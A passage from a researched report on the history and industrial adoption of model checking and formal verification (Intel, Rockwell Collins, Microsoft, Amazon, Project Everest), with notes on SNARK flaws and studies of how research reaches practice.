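On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they had "always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies' statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. So there is no public basis for saying whether the findings affect SNARKs.

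Newer cryptography is not automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack put no production systems at risk.

### Audits and machine-checked proofs

Defenders of proof systems can fairly reply that most of these flaws became public because the code was open and people were looking for them. Most of the cases that Chaliasos and colleagues collected came from audits. Auditing also had plenty of room to improve, since only five of the 75 audits that reported SNARK-related flaws had used tools designed to find them.

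Some projects add safeguards in case the proofs fail. A rollup may accept a result only if two different proof systems agree, or allow only approved operators to submit proofs. Chaliasos and colleagues call such measures suboptimal. Requiring approved operators brings back some of the trust that the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

Machine-checked verification goes further by having a computer check a mathematical proof that a circuit or verifier does what its engineers specified for every possible input, including dishonest ones. Zcash's developers had this done for Ironwood, a new pool. Sean Bowe, who had helped handle the 2018 flaw, said the work eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from it. Ironwood opened almost ten years after Zcash launched and 41 years after the first paper on interactive proofs.

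Such a check would probably have caught the missing constraint in Orchard, but it covers only what the engineers include. A verified circuit would not have protected Veil Cash from its unfinished setup, and verified code still depends on its cryptographic assumptions. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how people word the theorem, so experts often still have to check that it states what they meant.

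## The algorithms that made model checking usable

In the 1970s, researchers wrote proofs that programs were correct by hand. In a 2008 interview with Communications of the ACM, Allen Emerson recalled 15-page papers that each proved a half-page program correct. He and Edmund Clarke argued in 1981 that many designs needed no handwritten proof, because a computer can examine every possible state of a design if the number of states is limited.

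*Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1981) deals with programs that run at the same time and have to coordinate. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed much the same method in France, in a report of June 1981 and a conference paper of 1982. Both pairs represented a design as a graph of states, with arrows for the possible steps between them. They wrote the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli had proposed it in 1977 for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. Its basic operators are "always" and "eventually". Clarke and Emerson's version also distinguishes what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one.

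### Two programs and a printer

Suppose programs A and B share a printer and must never print at the same time. Each is idle, waiting or printing, and at every step exactly one of them changes state. In temporal logic, this requirement is AG ¬(A prints ∧ B prints), where the first A means "in every future", G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

In a careless design, a program checks that the other is not printing before it starts to wait, but does not check again before it prints. The model checker starts with both programs idle and works outwards:

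1. After one step, either A or B is waiting.
2. After two steps, both are waiting, or one is printing while the other is idle.
3. After three steps, one may be printing while the other waits.
4. After four steps, both may be printing.

The last state breaks the requirement, so the checker reports the path that led to it: A waits, B waits, A prints, B prints. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, because it occurs only if B checks in the short interval after A checks and before A prints.

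Now suppose the programmer moves the check, so that a program can start printing only if the other is not printing at that moment. The search finds eight reachable states, none of which has both programs printing. But the users also want every waiting program to print eventually, and this design does not guarantee it. This time the counterexample is a loop in which A waits forever while B repeatedly prints, finishes and starts waiting again.

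The programmer can fix this by recording which one started waiting first. "Both waiting" then becomes two states, bringing the total to nine. To find the states from which A is certain to print, the checker first labels those where A is already printing. In each later round, it labels any state whose next states all have the label.

| State | Possible next states | Labelled in round |
|---|---|---|
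| A printing, B idle | Both idle; A printing, B waiting | Start |
| A printing, B waiting | A idle, B waiting | Start |
| Both waiting, A first | A printing, B waiting | 1 |
| A waiting, B idle | A printing, B idle; both waiting, A first | 2 |
| A waiting, B printing | A waiting, B idle | 3 |
| Both waiting, B first | A waiting, B printing | 4 |
| Both idle | A waiting, B idle; A idle, B waiting | Never |
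| A idle, B waiting | A idle, B printing; both waiting, B first | Never |
| A idle, B printing | Both idle; A waiting, B printing | Never |

The checker labels all four states in which A is waiting, so the requirement holds for A and, by symmetry, for B. Without the record of which came first, the checker would label nothing after the start, because every state with A waiting would have an unlabelled next state.

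### Working code from the start

The 1981 paper already reported an experimental model checker running on a computer at Harvard. Clarke recalls in his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008) that an undergraduate wrote the checker and that it mishandled fairness conditions, which exclude unrealistic futures such as one where a program never gets a turn to run. Clarke and Emerson found the error while demonstrating the checker to Gregor Bochmann, an expert on communication protocols.

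The date of its replacement, EMC, is less certain. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla wrote in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986) that EMC had been "fully operational since January of 1982". But in the 1983 conference version, they reported that in October 1982 they were still debugging the part that handled fairness. The October date is more credible because they wrote it at the time, and it fits Clarke's recollection that he programmed EMC that autumn. So a flawed model checker existed when the founding paper appeared, and a reliable one followed within about two years.

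Clarke doubts that the 1981 algorithm could have handled even 1,000 states, because its running time grew with the square of the number of states. EMC's running time grew only in proportion to that number. It could check designs with 10,000 to 100,000 states, which was enough to find real mistakes. At about 100 states a second, the largest took about 17 minutes. Clarke's 2006 slides, *The Birth of Model Checking*, date the first use on hardware to 1983, when his student Bud Mishra found a bug in a circuit from a well-known textbook on chip design. These early checkers reported only true or false until another student, Michael Browne, added counterexamples in 1984.

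This founding date is also open to dispute. Pnueli had already proved in 1977 that a computer can in principle decide whether a finite-state system satisfies a temporal formula, and Clarke asks in his chapter whether Pnueli should get the credit for model checking. Gerard Holzmann's program Pan searched states without using temporal logic, and in November 1980 it found a bug in AT&T's telephone switching software. Exhaustive search was therefore useful before the founding papers, but temporal logic let engineers check a much wider range of requirements.

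Clarke told Communications of the ACM that theoreticians thought the combination trivial, while people who built systems thought it too theoretical.

### State explosion

Ten components with ten states each have up to 10 billion combined states. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion states a second, examining them all would take about 40 trillion years.

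Faster computers help little, because each extra register doubles the number of states, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more register in the same time. In their Turing lecture, Clarke and colleagues add that no algorithm can avoid this problem in the worst case, assuming that some problems can be solved with a feasible amount of memory but not in a feasible time. Progress has depended on finding structure in the designs that engineers actually build.

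Some of that structure lies in the order of events. If ten programs each take one step that does not affect the others, they can pass through 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished steps. The order does not change the result, so for many requirements the checker can follow a single order and visit only 11 of those combinations. Several researchers developed this idea, called partial order reduction, in the early 1990s. It mainly helped with software, whose parts often run independently. Hardware checking gained more from a different way of representing the states.

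### Sets of states as diagrams

In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student of Clarke's at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a checker could work with whole sets of states without listing their members. He used binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant, a professor there, had recently developed, according to Dr. Dobb's.

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the registers, always asked in the same order. The last answer determines whether a state belongs to the set. If two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram merges them. The set of all states in which an even number of 100 registers are on, for example, has about 6 × 10²⁹ members. But at each question, all that matters about the earlier registers is whether an odd or even number of them are on. The diagram therefore needs only one question for the first register and two for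 each of the other 99, or 199 in total.

To look for a fault, the checker can start with a diagram of the set of faulty states and calculate a diagram of all the states one step before them. This single operation may cover trillions of states. The checker adds the new states to the set and repeats the operation until the set stops growing. If the starting state is not in the final set, the design can never reach the fault.

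McMillan, Clarke and three colleagues published this method, symbolic model checking, in 1990. The title of their paper included the phrase "10²⁰ states and beyond", and other researchers later refined the method to handle more than 10¹²⁰ states. In 1992 Clarke's group used McMillan's program SMV to check the Futurebus+ cache coherence protocol, a set of rules for keeping copies of data consistent between processors. The protocol's designers had been working on it since 1988 and had checked it only informally. SMV found several errors they had missed. Clarke describes this as the first time an automatic tool had found errors in a standard of the engineering association IEEE.

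These state counts make the progress look larger than it was, since 10¹²⁰ states correspond to only about 400 one-bit registers. They are also a poor measure of difficulty. For example, a decision diagram can represent the set of all possible states of 100 registers without testing any register, because every state belongs to the set.

The order of the questions can matter more than the number of states. Suppose a circuit compares two 32-bit numbers. If the questions cover the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each, and so on, the diagram needs 96 of them. If they cover all the bits of one number before the other, the diagram has to distinguish more than four billion possibilities. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order.

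### Searching for short failures

In 1999 Clarke, Armin Biere and two colleagues published bounded model checking, a method that did not need these diagrams. It checks whether a design can fail within a fixed number of steps. To do this, it translates the problem into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

For the careless printer design, the formula would require that both programs start idle, that each later state follows from the one before by a permitted step, and that both programs are printing in the last state. The formula has no solution for one, two or three steps, but for four steps the solver finds a solution whose values give the same counterexample as before.

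The problem is hard in theory, but SAT solvers had become far better at the formulas that come up in practice. Clarke's example in the 2009 lecture is a circuit with 9,510 latches, each storing one bit, and up to about 10²⁸⁶³ states. The formula had four million variables, and the solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest bug, which was 37 steps long. The result was recent at the time, so it also reflects improvements in solvers and computers since 1999.

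A search for short failures, however, cannot normally show that a design is correct. If a fault appears only when a 32-bit counter overflows, it may take more than four billion steps to reach, and a search of the first 37 will miss it. The checker could in principle prove correctness by searching up to a length beyond which no new states remain, but that length is hard to calculate. Even so, Clarke thought in 2009 that bounded checking of hardware was probably the most widely used form of model checking. Engineers were evidently willing to give up a guarantee of correctness for a faster way of finding bugs.

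### Removing detail and putting it back

Much of a large program is irrelevant to any one requirement. If a program must never unlock a file that it has not locked, the value of a 32-bit page counter probably does not matter. Ignoring the counter can reduce the number of states by a factor of up to four billion. But it is hard to know which details are safe to ignore.

Clarke, Orna Grumberg and three colleagues automated this choice in 2000, building on Robert Kurshan's earlier work on circuits. Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts with a rough model that allows everything the program can do, and usually more. If no execution of the rough model goes wrong, no execution of the program can either. If the checker finds a counterexample, the method tests whether the program could follow the same path.

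Suppose the program locks the file only if a flag is on, later unlocks it only if the same flag is on, and never changes the flag in between. In a model that leaves out the flag, the program can skip the locking step and still unlock the file. The checker tests this path against the real program and finds that the path would require the flag to be both off and on. It adds the flag to the model and starts again. This time it finds no violation, without ever having to add the page counter.

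In the worst case, the checker has to put back every detail, and the original state explosion returns. The method still worked well enough for Microsoft to use it in SLAM, a tool that looks for errors in Windows device drivers. Sifakis estimated in 2008 that model checking in general could verify programs of perhaps 10,000 lines.

| Method | Published | Reported size | What it means if the checker finds no error |
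|---|---|---|---|
| Listing each state (EMC) | 1983 | 10⁴ to 10⁵ states | The model meets the requirement |
| Symbolic model checking | 1990 | 10²⁰ states, later 10¹²⁰ | The model meets the requirement |
| Bounded model checking | 1999 | A circuit with 9,510 latches, by 2009 | There is no failure within the chosen number of steps |
| Abstraction refinement | 2000 | Depends on how much detail the checker can ignore | The original model meets the requirement |

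### Why the prototype came so early

Pinocchio appeared 28 years after the first paper on interactive proofs, whereas model checking had a prototype in its first year. The main reason for the difference is that the original model-checking algorithm could handle small designs, and some small designs, such as a communication protocol with a few hundred states, were worth checking. Model-checking researchers could therefore look for real bugs while they worked on larger designs, but proof-system researchers first had to find a proof protocol that was practical to run.

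In both fields, better algorithms mattered more than faster computers. If speeds doubled every two years, computers became about 11 times faster between 1983 and 1990, enough to handle three or four more registers. Going from 10⁵ to 10²⁰ states corresponds to about 50 more registers. The comparison is rough, because researchers tend to report their most favourable examples. Emerson also credits larger memories with allowing more powerful checkers.

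The delay between finding a component and using it also differed. McMillan applied Bryant's diagrams to model checking soon after Bryant developed them, whereas the main components of the proof systems of 2007 to 2011 had been available for about 15 years. It probably helped McMillan that Clarke's group already had a working program, knew what limited it, and worked at the same university as Bryant.

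### Writing the model and the requirement

Even with these algorithms, people still had to decide what to check. Software can generate an exact model of a chip from the engineers' design files, and Sifakis thinks this is probably why model checking succeeded so quickly with hardware. To model ordinary software, someone first has to define precisely what each instruction in the programming language does. Sifakis said in 2009 that nobody knew how to build equally detailed models of software and hardware working together.

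People who write a model also have to make assumptions about the world outside the design. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla used EMC to check the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable line and marks each one with an extra bit so that the receiver can recognise duplicates. The model had 251 states. All three of their requirements were false in the first check, because the model allowed the line to lose every copy of a message forever. When they limited the check to futures in which the sender and receiver kept making progress, all three were true. EMC could not check whether a real line would behave that way. Biere and Kick (1995), in *A case study on different modeling approaches based on model checking*, later verified many versions of the same protocol, using several ways of modelling it.

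A requirement can also be too weak. A printer that never prints anything satisfies the rule that two programs must not print at once. Software can detect contradictory requirements, but Sifakis wrote that there was no agreement on what would make a set of requirements complete, or on how to achieve completeness. Engineers did not yet have a rigorous notation for some requirements, including privacy.

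## What companies report about model checking in chips and software

The first industrial designs that researchers model-checked were mostly protocols. These were small enough for the tools of the time, and a mistake in a published standard could end up in many companies' products. In 1992, Clarke's group found errors in the Futurebus+ standard. A few years later, Ulrich Stern and David Dill at Stanford found several errors in a similar standard, the Scalable Coherent Interface. Between 1989 and 1992, five engineers at AT&T checked 145 requirements for a telephone signalling protocol and found 112 errors. More than half of the original requirements were logically inconsistent.

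Companies seldom publish failures, so most of the accounts available describe projects that went well. Some successes also go unreported. Miller, of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, writes in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that industry has less need than researchers to publicise this work.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division, which looked up each digit of the answer in a table. The digits could be negative, so the chip could correct a guess that was slightly too high. In dividing 58 by 2, for example, a guess of 3 for the tens digit is too high, because 30 × 2 is 60. A units digit of −1 corrects it, giving 30 − 1 = 29.

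The Pentium divided in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. If the table gave 0 where the correct digit was 2, the later digits could add back at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, or two-thirds of a unit, which was too little to correct the error. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), based on an examination of the chip under a microscope, traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in defining the table. The mistake left out 16 of the 2,048 entries, and five of those caused wrong answers. Intel had said in 1994 that a faulty script had dropped five entries.

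Intel found the error in its own tests in May 1994. It affected about one in nine billion values, so Intel considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong answer, and his emails about it spread online. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers in December, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

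Random testing before manufacture had little chance of finding such a rare error. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that even for the Core i7, a much later processor, Intel's simulation of the complete chip ran at only two to three cycles a second. At three divisions a second, one simulator would need about 95 years to perform nine billion divisions.

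### What Intel was doing before the bug

The usual story is that this loss made Intel take up formal verification, the family of mathematical methods that includes model checking. *JasperGold* (McLellan, 2019) quotes Intel's Bob Bentley as saying that formal approaches "suddenly gained a lot of traction" after the bug and that in 1996 Intel began proving properties of its floating-point unit, which handles arithmetic on fractions and very large numbers. *Verification as if your life depends on it* (Gerth, 2001) adds that Intel founded a research group, Strategic CAD Labs, because of the bug. The group had 33 researchers by 2001.

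But Intel had been building model-checking systems for hardware since 1990. It also used a related method, equivalence checking, while designing the Pentium. Engineers first described what each circuit should do, then drew the circuit. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that translated the drawing back into logic and proved that it matched the description. For the circuits the tool covered, engineers no longer had to write tests comparing the two.

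Equivalence checking would probably have missed the division bug. The mistake was in the table's definition, and a circuit that reproduces a wrong table passes the check. To catch the bug, engineers would have had to compare the circuit with the mathematics of division.

Intel already had people working on formal verification when the bug became public in 1994, and the bug gave its managers a strong reason to pay for proofs about arithmetic. The common story is therefore right about why Intel funded these proofs and chose arithmetic, but wrong that the bug started the work there. Interest elsewhere didn't depend on the bug either, since Rockwell Collins began a NASA-funded trial of formal verification on a processor in 1993.

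### Intel from 1996 to 2017

Arithmetic was a good place to start because engineers already had an exact requirement. The 1985 IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires each basic operation to return the exact answer, rounded in a specified way.

Intel's main method for verifying arithmetic circuits was symbolic trajectory evaluation, which simulates a circuit with symbols in place of some or all of its input values. If a circuit adds two bits, a and b, the simulation returns a formula for each output bit that covers all four input combinations. Gerth treats the method as a basic form of model checking, but it dates from around 1990 and works differently from the 1981 algorithm. It follows a circuit for a limited number of steps, which suits arithmetic better than logic with many feedback loops.

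Even addition was difficult to verify. Before adding two floating-point numbers, the circuit has to shift one of them by an amount that depends on both, and this made the decision diagrams too large. Gerth's colleagues split the proof into cases, each with a fixed shift, and confirmed that they had left none out by using a theorem prover, a program that helps people build mathematical proofs and checks each step. *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design* (Jones, O'Leary and Seger, 2001) describes this combination of tools as the result of several years' use on Intel's designs.

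The first such project, on the Pentium Pro, was essentially one-off research. For the Pentium 4, which Intel launched in 2000, the product organisation did the work itself and repeated the proofs as the design changed. Schubert says in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that the main aim was to prove the design correct and that finding bugs was secondary. By May 2001 Gerth could call the verification of floating-point circuits "mostly routine".

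Gerth was less satisfied with the rest of the chip. Symbolic model checking could handle about 400 state variables in a circuit with complex control logic, and symbolic trajectory evaluation could handle about 8,000 where the control logic was simple. Neither limit was growing as fast as the chips. Early projects had checked designs that engineers had already tested thoroughly, so they found few new bugs, which made it hard to show managers the benefit.

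The Core i7 team tried to solve this problem by replacing much of the testing. Their work covered the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of elementary instruction. Five to eight people worked on it at any time, about 20 person-years in total. They used ordinary simulation early on, but dropped the later stage in which engineers list interesting situations and run random tests until they have covered most of them. Kaivola and colleagues write that the team was about as large as a normal testing team, or slightly larger.

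Three bugs in the cluster reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of these five bugs involved an incorrect formal specification, and the other two were in logic the team had not finished verifying. In one case, the circuit and its specification matched even though both were wrong, because they had inherited the same outdated behaviour from an earlier project.

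The low number of bugs is encouraging but weak evidence that formal verification beats testing, because parts of a processor differ in difficulty and Intel had been developing proofs and reusable code for this part for about ten years. The project is better evidence about the effort formal verification takes, because it shows that an experienced team could skip much of the usual testing and still finish a commercial design.

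Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, reports that Intel was still using formal verification and by then routinely verified all of the more than 3,000 elementary instructions in its execution clusters. Every design also went through equivalence checking before manufacture, and the tools were easy enough for any design engineer to run.

Gelsinger and colleagues write that in other parts of the chip the promise of formal verification "did not fully materialize", and that simulation still used more than 80% of the computing resources. In a 2017 talk, Intel's graphics group was still asking why so few engineers had adopted the methods (KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*). By Seger's account, model checking in the narrower sense, with a full search of the reachable states, was only then coming into wider use at Intel.

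### Aircraft software at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins started with theorem proving. In 1993 and 1994, its engineers worked with the research institute SRI to verify the microcode (the built-in program that carries out each instruction) of the AAMP5, a processor for aircraft. They completed proofs for 11 of the processor's 209 instructions, at an average of 308 hours each. The proofs exposed two errors planted as a test, and writing the specification exposed two real ones.

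A second trial, on the AAMP-FV, a simpler processor that the company never manufactured, took about 38 hours per instruction. Miller credits reusable proofs and engineers who had learned to write the specifications themselves. But the company had also designed the processor to be easy to verify, so experience explains only part of the eightfold reduction in time.

The company then applied model checking to software. In an early project, it checked the logic that decides which flight modes are active in the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. The model checker found 17 errors, and the system's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of them.

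A larger project, reported in 2006, applied model checking to the ADGS-2100 Window Manager, the software that decides which information appears on each cockpit display, including after a screen or computer fails. Engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. The software's largest component had about 10³⁷ reachable states. At first, specialists had to help translate each new version of the design for the model checker. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, the developers began writing properties themselves, and by the end of the project they were checking them after every design change.

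Miller also reports a rare direct comparison of model checking with testing. Two teams independently examined part of the flight control software for an uncrewed aircraft built by Lockheed Martin. The model-checking team found 12 errors, while the testing team found none despite spending nearly 50% more time.

The result is less decisive than it sounds. Miller notes that the tests were not comprehensive. Three of the 12 errors concerned features that the developers had not yet added, one was redundant, and two led to changes in the requirements. Lockheed Martin rated the other six too minor to affect the safety of flight. Still, many of the errors involved unusual combinations of failures and would have been hard to find by testing at a reasonable cost.

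Model checking worked less well on calculations. Another part of the flight software used floating-point numbers throughout, and the engineers had to replace them with approximations. The model checker still helped them find five errors, but it could no longer prove that the original design was correct.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft began developing SLAM, a tool for checking drivers. Drivers let Windows operate hardware such as printers. Other companies write many of them, and a faulty one can crash the computer. Microsoft wrote the rules for how a driver must use Windows, so developers could run the checker without writing any temporal logic. In 2006 Microsoft included a version called Static Driver Verifier in its kit for outside developers.

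Microsoft offered Static Driver Verifier, a model checking tool for Windows drivers, for about 18 years. It left the tool out of the driver kit for the 2024 release of Windows 11 and now recommends CodeQL instead, which searches code for patterns that suggest an error. CodeQL does not generally explore every path a driver could take, so developers lost some of the thoroughness of model checking.

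Amazon's cloud division started using TLA+ in 2011. Leslie Lamport designed this notation for describing a system's possible states and steps, and it comes with a model checker. Chris Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon reported that seven teams had used it on ten large systems by early 2014. Engineers needed two to three weeks to learn enough to get useful results.

In DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, the model checker found an error that could have lost customers' data. The error took at least 35 steps to trigger, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. But Amazon's engineers had to write these models by hand, so a correct model did not guarantee that the program followed it.

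Later work at Amazon tried to close this gap. In 2025 Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai described the growing use of P, a language in which engineers model a system as separate components that exchange messages. P looks more like ordinary programming than TLA+ does. Amazon used it when strengthening the consistency guarantees of its S3 storage service, so that anyone reading a file would see the latest version. A companion tool compares a running system's records with the model, but it can detect only departures that actually occur.

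Amazon has therefore used model checking for well over a decade, though it changed tools during that time. Neither account gives the share of Amazon's teams that use it, so we can't tell from them whether it is normal there.

### Project Everest

Microsoft Research started Project Everest in 2016, using theorem proving to build verified replacements for the software that secures web connections. In June 2025 its members gave an unusually frank account of nine years of successes and failures in Project Everest Team (2025), *Project Everest*. Bryan Parno, who had also helped build Pinocchio, was a co-author.

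About 17 of the cryptographic algorithms in Mozilla's security library now come from the project. The Linux kernel and Python also use some of its code. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used parsers generated by the project's tools to check the headers of every message in its virtual networks. A parser reads incoming data and rejects anything in the wrong format, so mistakes in it can let attackers in.

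The team originally planned a machine-checked proof of the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on the keys for a connection, but never finished it. Microsoft used the unverified handshake code for a while, then replaced it with its own standard library. The team also found 26 errors in its proof tool, F*, that could have made it accept false proofs. Most appeared only in programs that a typical user would rarely write.

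Everest succeeded with small components that other companies could adopt one at a time. The tools produced readable C code, so customers could inspect it and maintain it even if the researchers left. The code also had to be fast, because the Microsoft product teams that adopted the parsers would accept at most a 2% loss in network throughput.

### Dates for chips and software

| | Production use | Years after 1981 | Routine use |
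|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1996 for research on a commercial design, 2000 for work by a product team | 15 to 19 | Arithmetic at Intel by 2001, and whole execution clusters by 2015 |
| Software | 2006, for Windows drivers and cockpit displays | 25 | Some teams at Rockwell Collins and Amazon, but not most programmers |

The dates for chips include symbolic trajectory evaluation, which reached production use only six to ten years after it began around 1990. The table also leaves out AT&T's project of 1989 to 1992. Counting it would put software ahead of chips, at about 11 years, but the project covered a single protocol and did not make model checking common in software. The two fields differ more clearly in routine use than in the date of first use.

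### Why chip designers adopted it more widely

Mistakes in chips usually cost more than mistakes in software. Intel had to replace Pentium chips, whereas a software company can often send its customers an update. Most of the software companies that adopted model checking had to worry about unusually serious errors, such as a blank cockpit display or lost data that no update could restore.

Control logic is harder to specify than arithmetic. This explains the differences within Intel better than cost does, because mistakes in the two are equally permanent. *Chips with Confidence*, a set of slides on Intel's tools, calls clear specifications "more valuable than gold" and says that engineers can write them for arithmetic. For other functions, the intended behaviour is described mainly in English.

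Formal requirements can also be wrong. Intel encouraged its designers to write short machine-readable assertions about their circuits, but *SystemVerilog Assertion Linting* reports that many of them did not mean what the designer intended. Software teams often have even less to start from. For some of Microsoft's network code, the Everest team had to work out the specification by reading and testing the existing program, and the specification eventually described more than a hundred kinds of message.

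The remaining difference is how well the methods fit existing tools. Model checkers can work directly from a chip's design files, and Intel uses the same assertions for simulation and formal verification. The *System Verilog Assertion Linting* slides state that these assertions found 20% of the logic bugs reported on one project, but don't give separate figures for simulation and formal verification.

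Ordinary software rarely comes with anything comparable, but engineers at Rockwell Collins already drew their designs in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, and generated the final code from them. Miller argues that it is far easier to build verification tools around the languages a company already uses than to persuade it to switch. Hundreds of engineers may have trained in those languages, and in aviation the certification authorities have to accept the whole process.

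## Surveys and historical studies of how research reaches practice

The experience of Intel or Amazon cannot show how long a technique usually takes to spread. Few researchers have tried to measure this, and those who have used different start and end points.

### How long software techniques took to mature

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) is a widely cited measurement of how long software techniques take to reach practice, published in the same year as the first paper on interactive proofs. It compares the histories of techniques that researchers had mostly begun developing in the 1960s and 1970s, including the Unix operating system, formal verification and a US Air Force regulation on buying software. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, criticises this definition of a technology as too loose, because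 an operating system and a regulation are hard to compare.

Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases. The first is basic research, and the second is concept formulation, when people discuss solutions to parts of the problem. In the next three phases, they develop a full solution, use it within their own group, and pass it to outsiders. The last phase is popularization, with milestones when the solution reaches 40% and 70% of the community.

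By Pfleeger's account, the techniques took an average of 17 years to go from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23. These times would have been longer if counted from basic research and shorter if counted only up to the first outside users.

Summaries of the study differ on what it measured. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, starts the 23-year case at basic research. Locklear and Pfleeger both also give a figure of 7.5 years for a developed technique to come into wide use. Locklear seems to include those years in the 17-year figure, but Pfleeger's wording could mean that they came afterwards, which would make the total 24.5 years.

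The average also rests on few cases. Locklear lists 14 techniques, and only six had reached popularization by 1985. Five others, including formal verification, had outside users but were not yet common. An average that leaves out unfinished cases tends to be too short, because slow techniques are more likely to be unfinished when the study ends. Redwine and Riddle warned that they had too few cases to establish a normal time. They thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technique's timeline from those of others.

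Later researchers applied the same six phases to other fields. Locklear cites a 2016 history of software architecture for robots in which the progression also took about 20 years. This only weakly confirms the 1985 result, because the researchers already knew that result and had to choose which event marked the start of each phase.

Other studies have started with successful technologies and practices and traced the research behind them. In the 2000s, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, sponsored histories of how research had influenced established practices, such as the way programming languages handle errors in a running program. Since 1995, the US National Academies have published a chart that links computing research to large industries. For fields such as graphics and networking, parallel lines show university research, industrial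 research and products, up to the point where the field became a billion-dollar industry. Fields typically took more than ten years to reach that point.

Creating a billion-dollar industry is a demanding test of whether research has reached practice, and a poor one for methods of checking work. A chip company can rely on model checking for decades without selling it, so its use would hardly affect a chart that traces research to industries of that size.

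### What specialists say

For *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products* (2024), Fischer, Trummová and colleagues interviewed 21 cryptographers, each with at least ten years' experience. The researchers found the first three through their own contacts and the other 18 through recommendations, focusing on people who had already gotten cryptography adopted. The median interview lasted 84 minutes. Near the end of the later interviews, the researchers read out strong statements from earlier ones and asked for a response, which helped them find where the experts disagreed.

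The interviews were about obstacles, so they do not give an average lag. The cryptographers described misunderstandings between the groups involved, unclear responsibilities, conflicting incentives, and products that were hard to use. A new method usually passes from researchers to a standards body, then to the programmers of a shared library, and then to product developers. Responsibility could get lost along the way if, for example, the researchers expect the standards body to remove a dangerous option, while the standards body expects the library's programmers to do it.

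Encrypted email shows that a finished standard can go almost unused. Two systems, PGP and S/MIME, have been available since the 1990s. Fischer and colleagues cite a study of 27 years of email at a large university, in which about 5% of users had ever used either system and 0.06% of messages were encrypted. The technique reached practice quickly if measured by the date of first use, but has barely reached it if measured by the share of messages protected.

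*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) is the largest of these studies of specialists to cover formal methods such as model checking and theorem proving. Its 30 questions went to 170 leading specialists, and 130 replied, an unusually high rate. The respondents included the model-checking pioneers Emerson and Sifakis.

One survey question was whether it is possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods. About 62% of the respondents, who were leaders in the field, answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and the other 38% answered "probably" or "definitely". But the comments showed that some people who chose opposite answers held the same view, that formal methods are necessary for complex systems and unnecessary for simple ones. They answered differently only because they had different kinds of system in mind.

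In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller studied deductive verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They contacted 56 practitioners, interviewed 30, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Only nine interviewees worked in industry, but 27 of the 30 interviews covered industrial projects.

| What interviewees said about deductive verification | Number out of 29 |
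|---|---|
| It is most useful when the software is critical | 22 |
| Finding bugs was an example of success | 12 |
| It needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Its costs and benefits are a barrier to adoption | 10 |
| It suits code that many people use | 8 |
| It is hard to persuade non-specialists of its value | 6 |

The interviews were open-ended, so these numbers show how many people raised a point, and the rest did not necessarily disagree. One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". Brugger and colleagues also found that engineers may have to repair a proof whenever the program changes, a problem that earlier research had mostly overlooked. The engineers had no mature tools for these repairs.

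### How many chip projects use it

Unlike the other fields, chip design has a repeated survey of how many projects use these methods. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, runs the current version with the Wilson Research Group. The survey covers formal property checking, of which model checking is the main example.

| Survey | Reported use | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19% | "Formal verification", which some respondents may have taken to include equivalence checking |
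| 2010 | 29% | The same |
| 2012 | About 32% | Property checking, automatic checks, or both |
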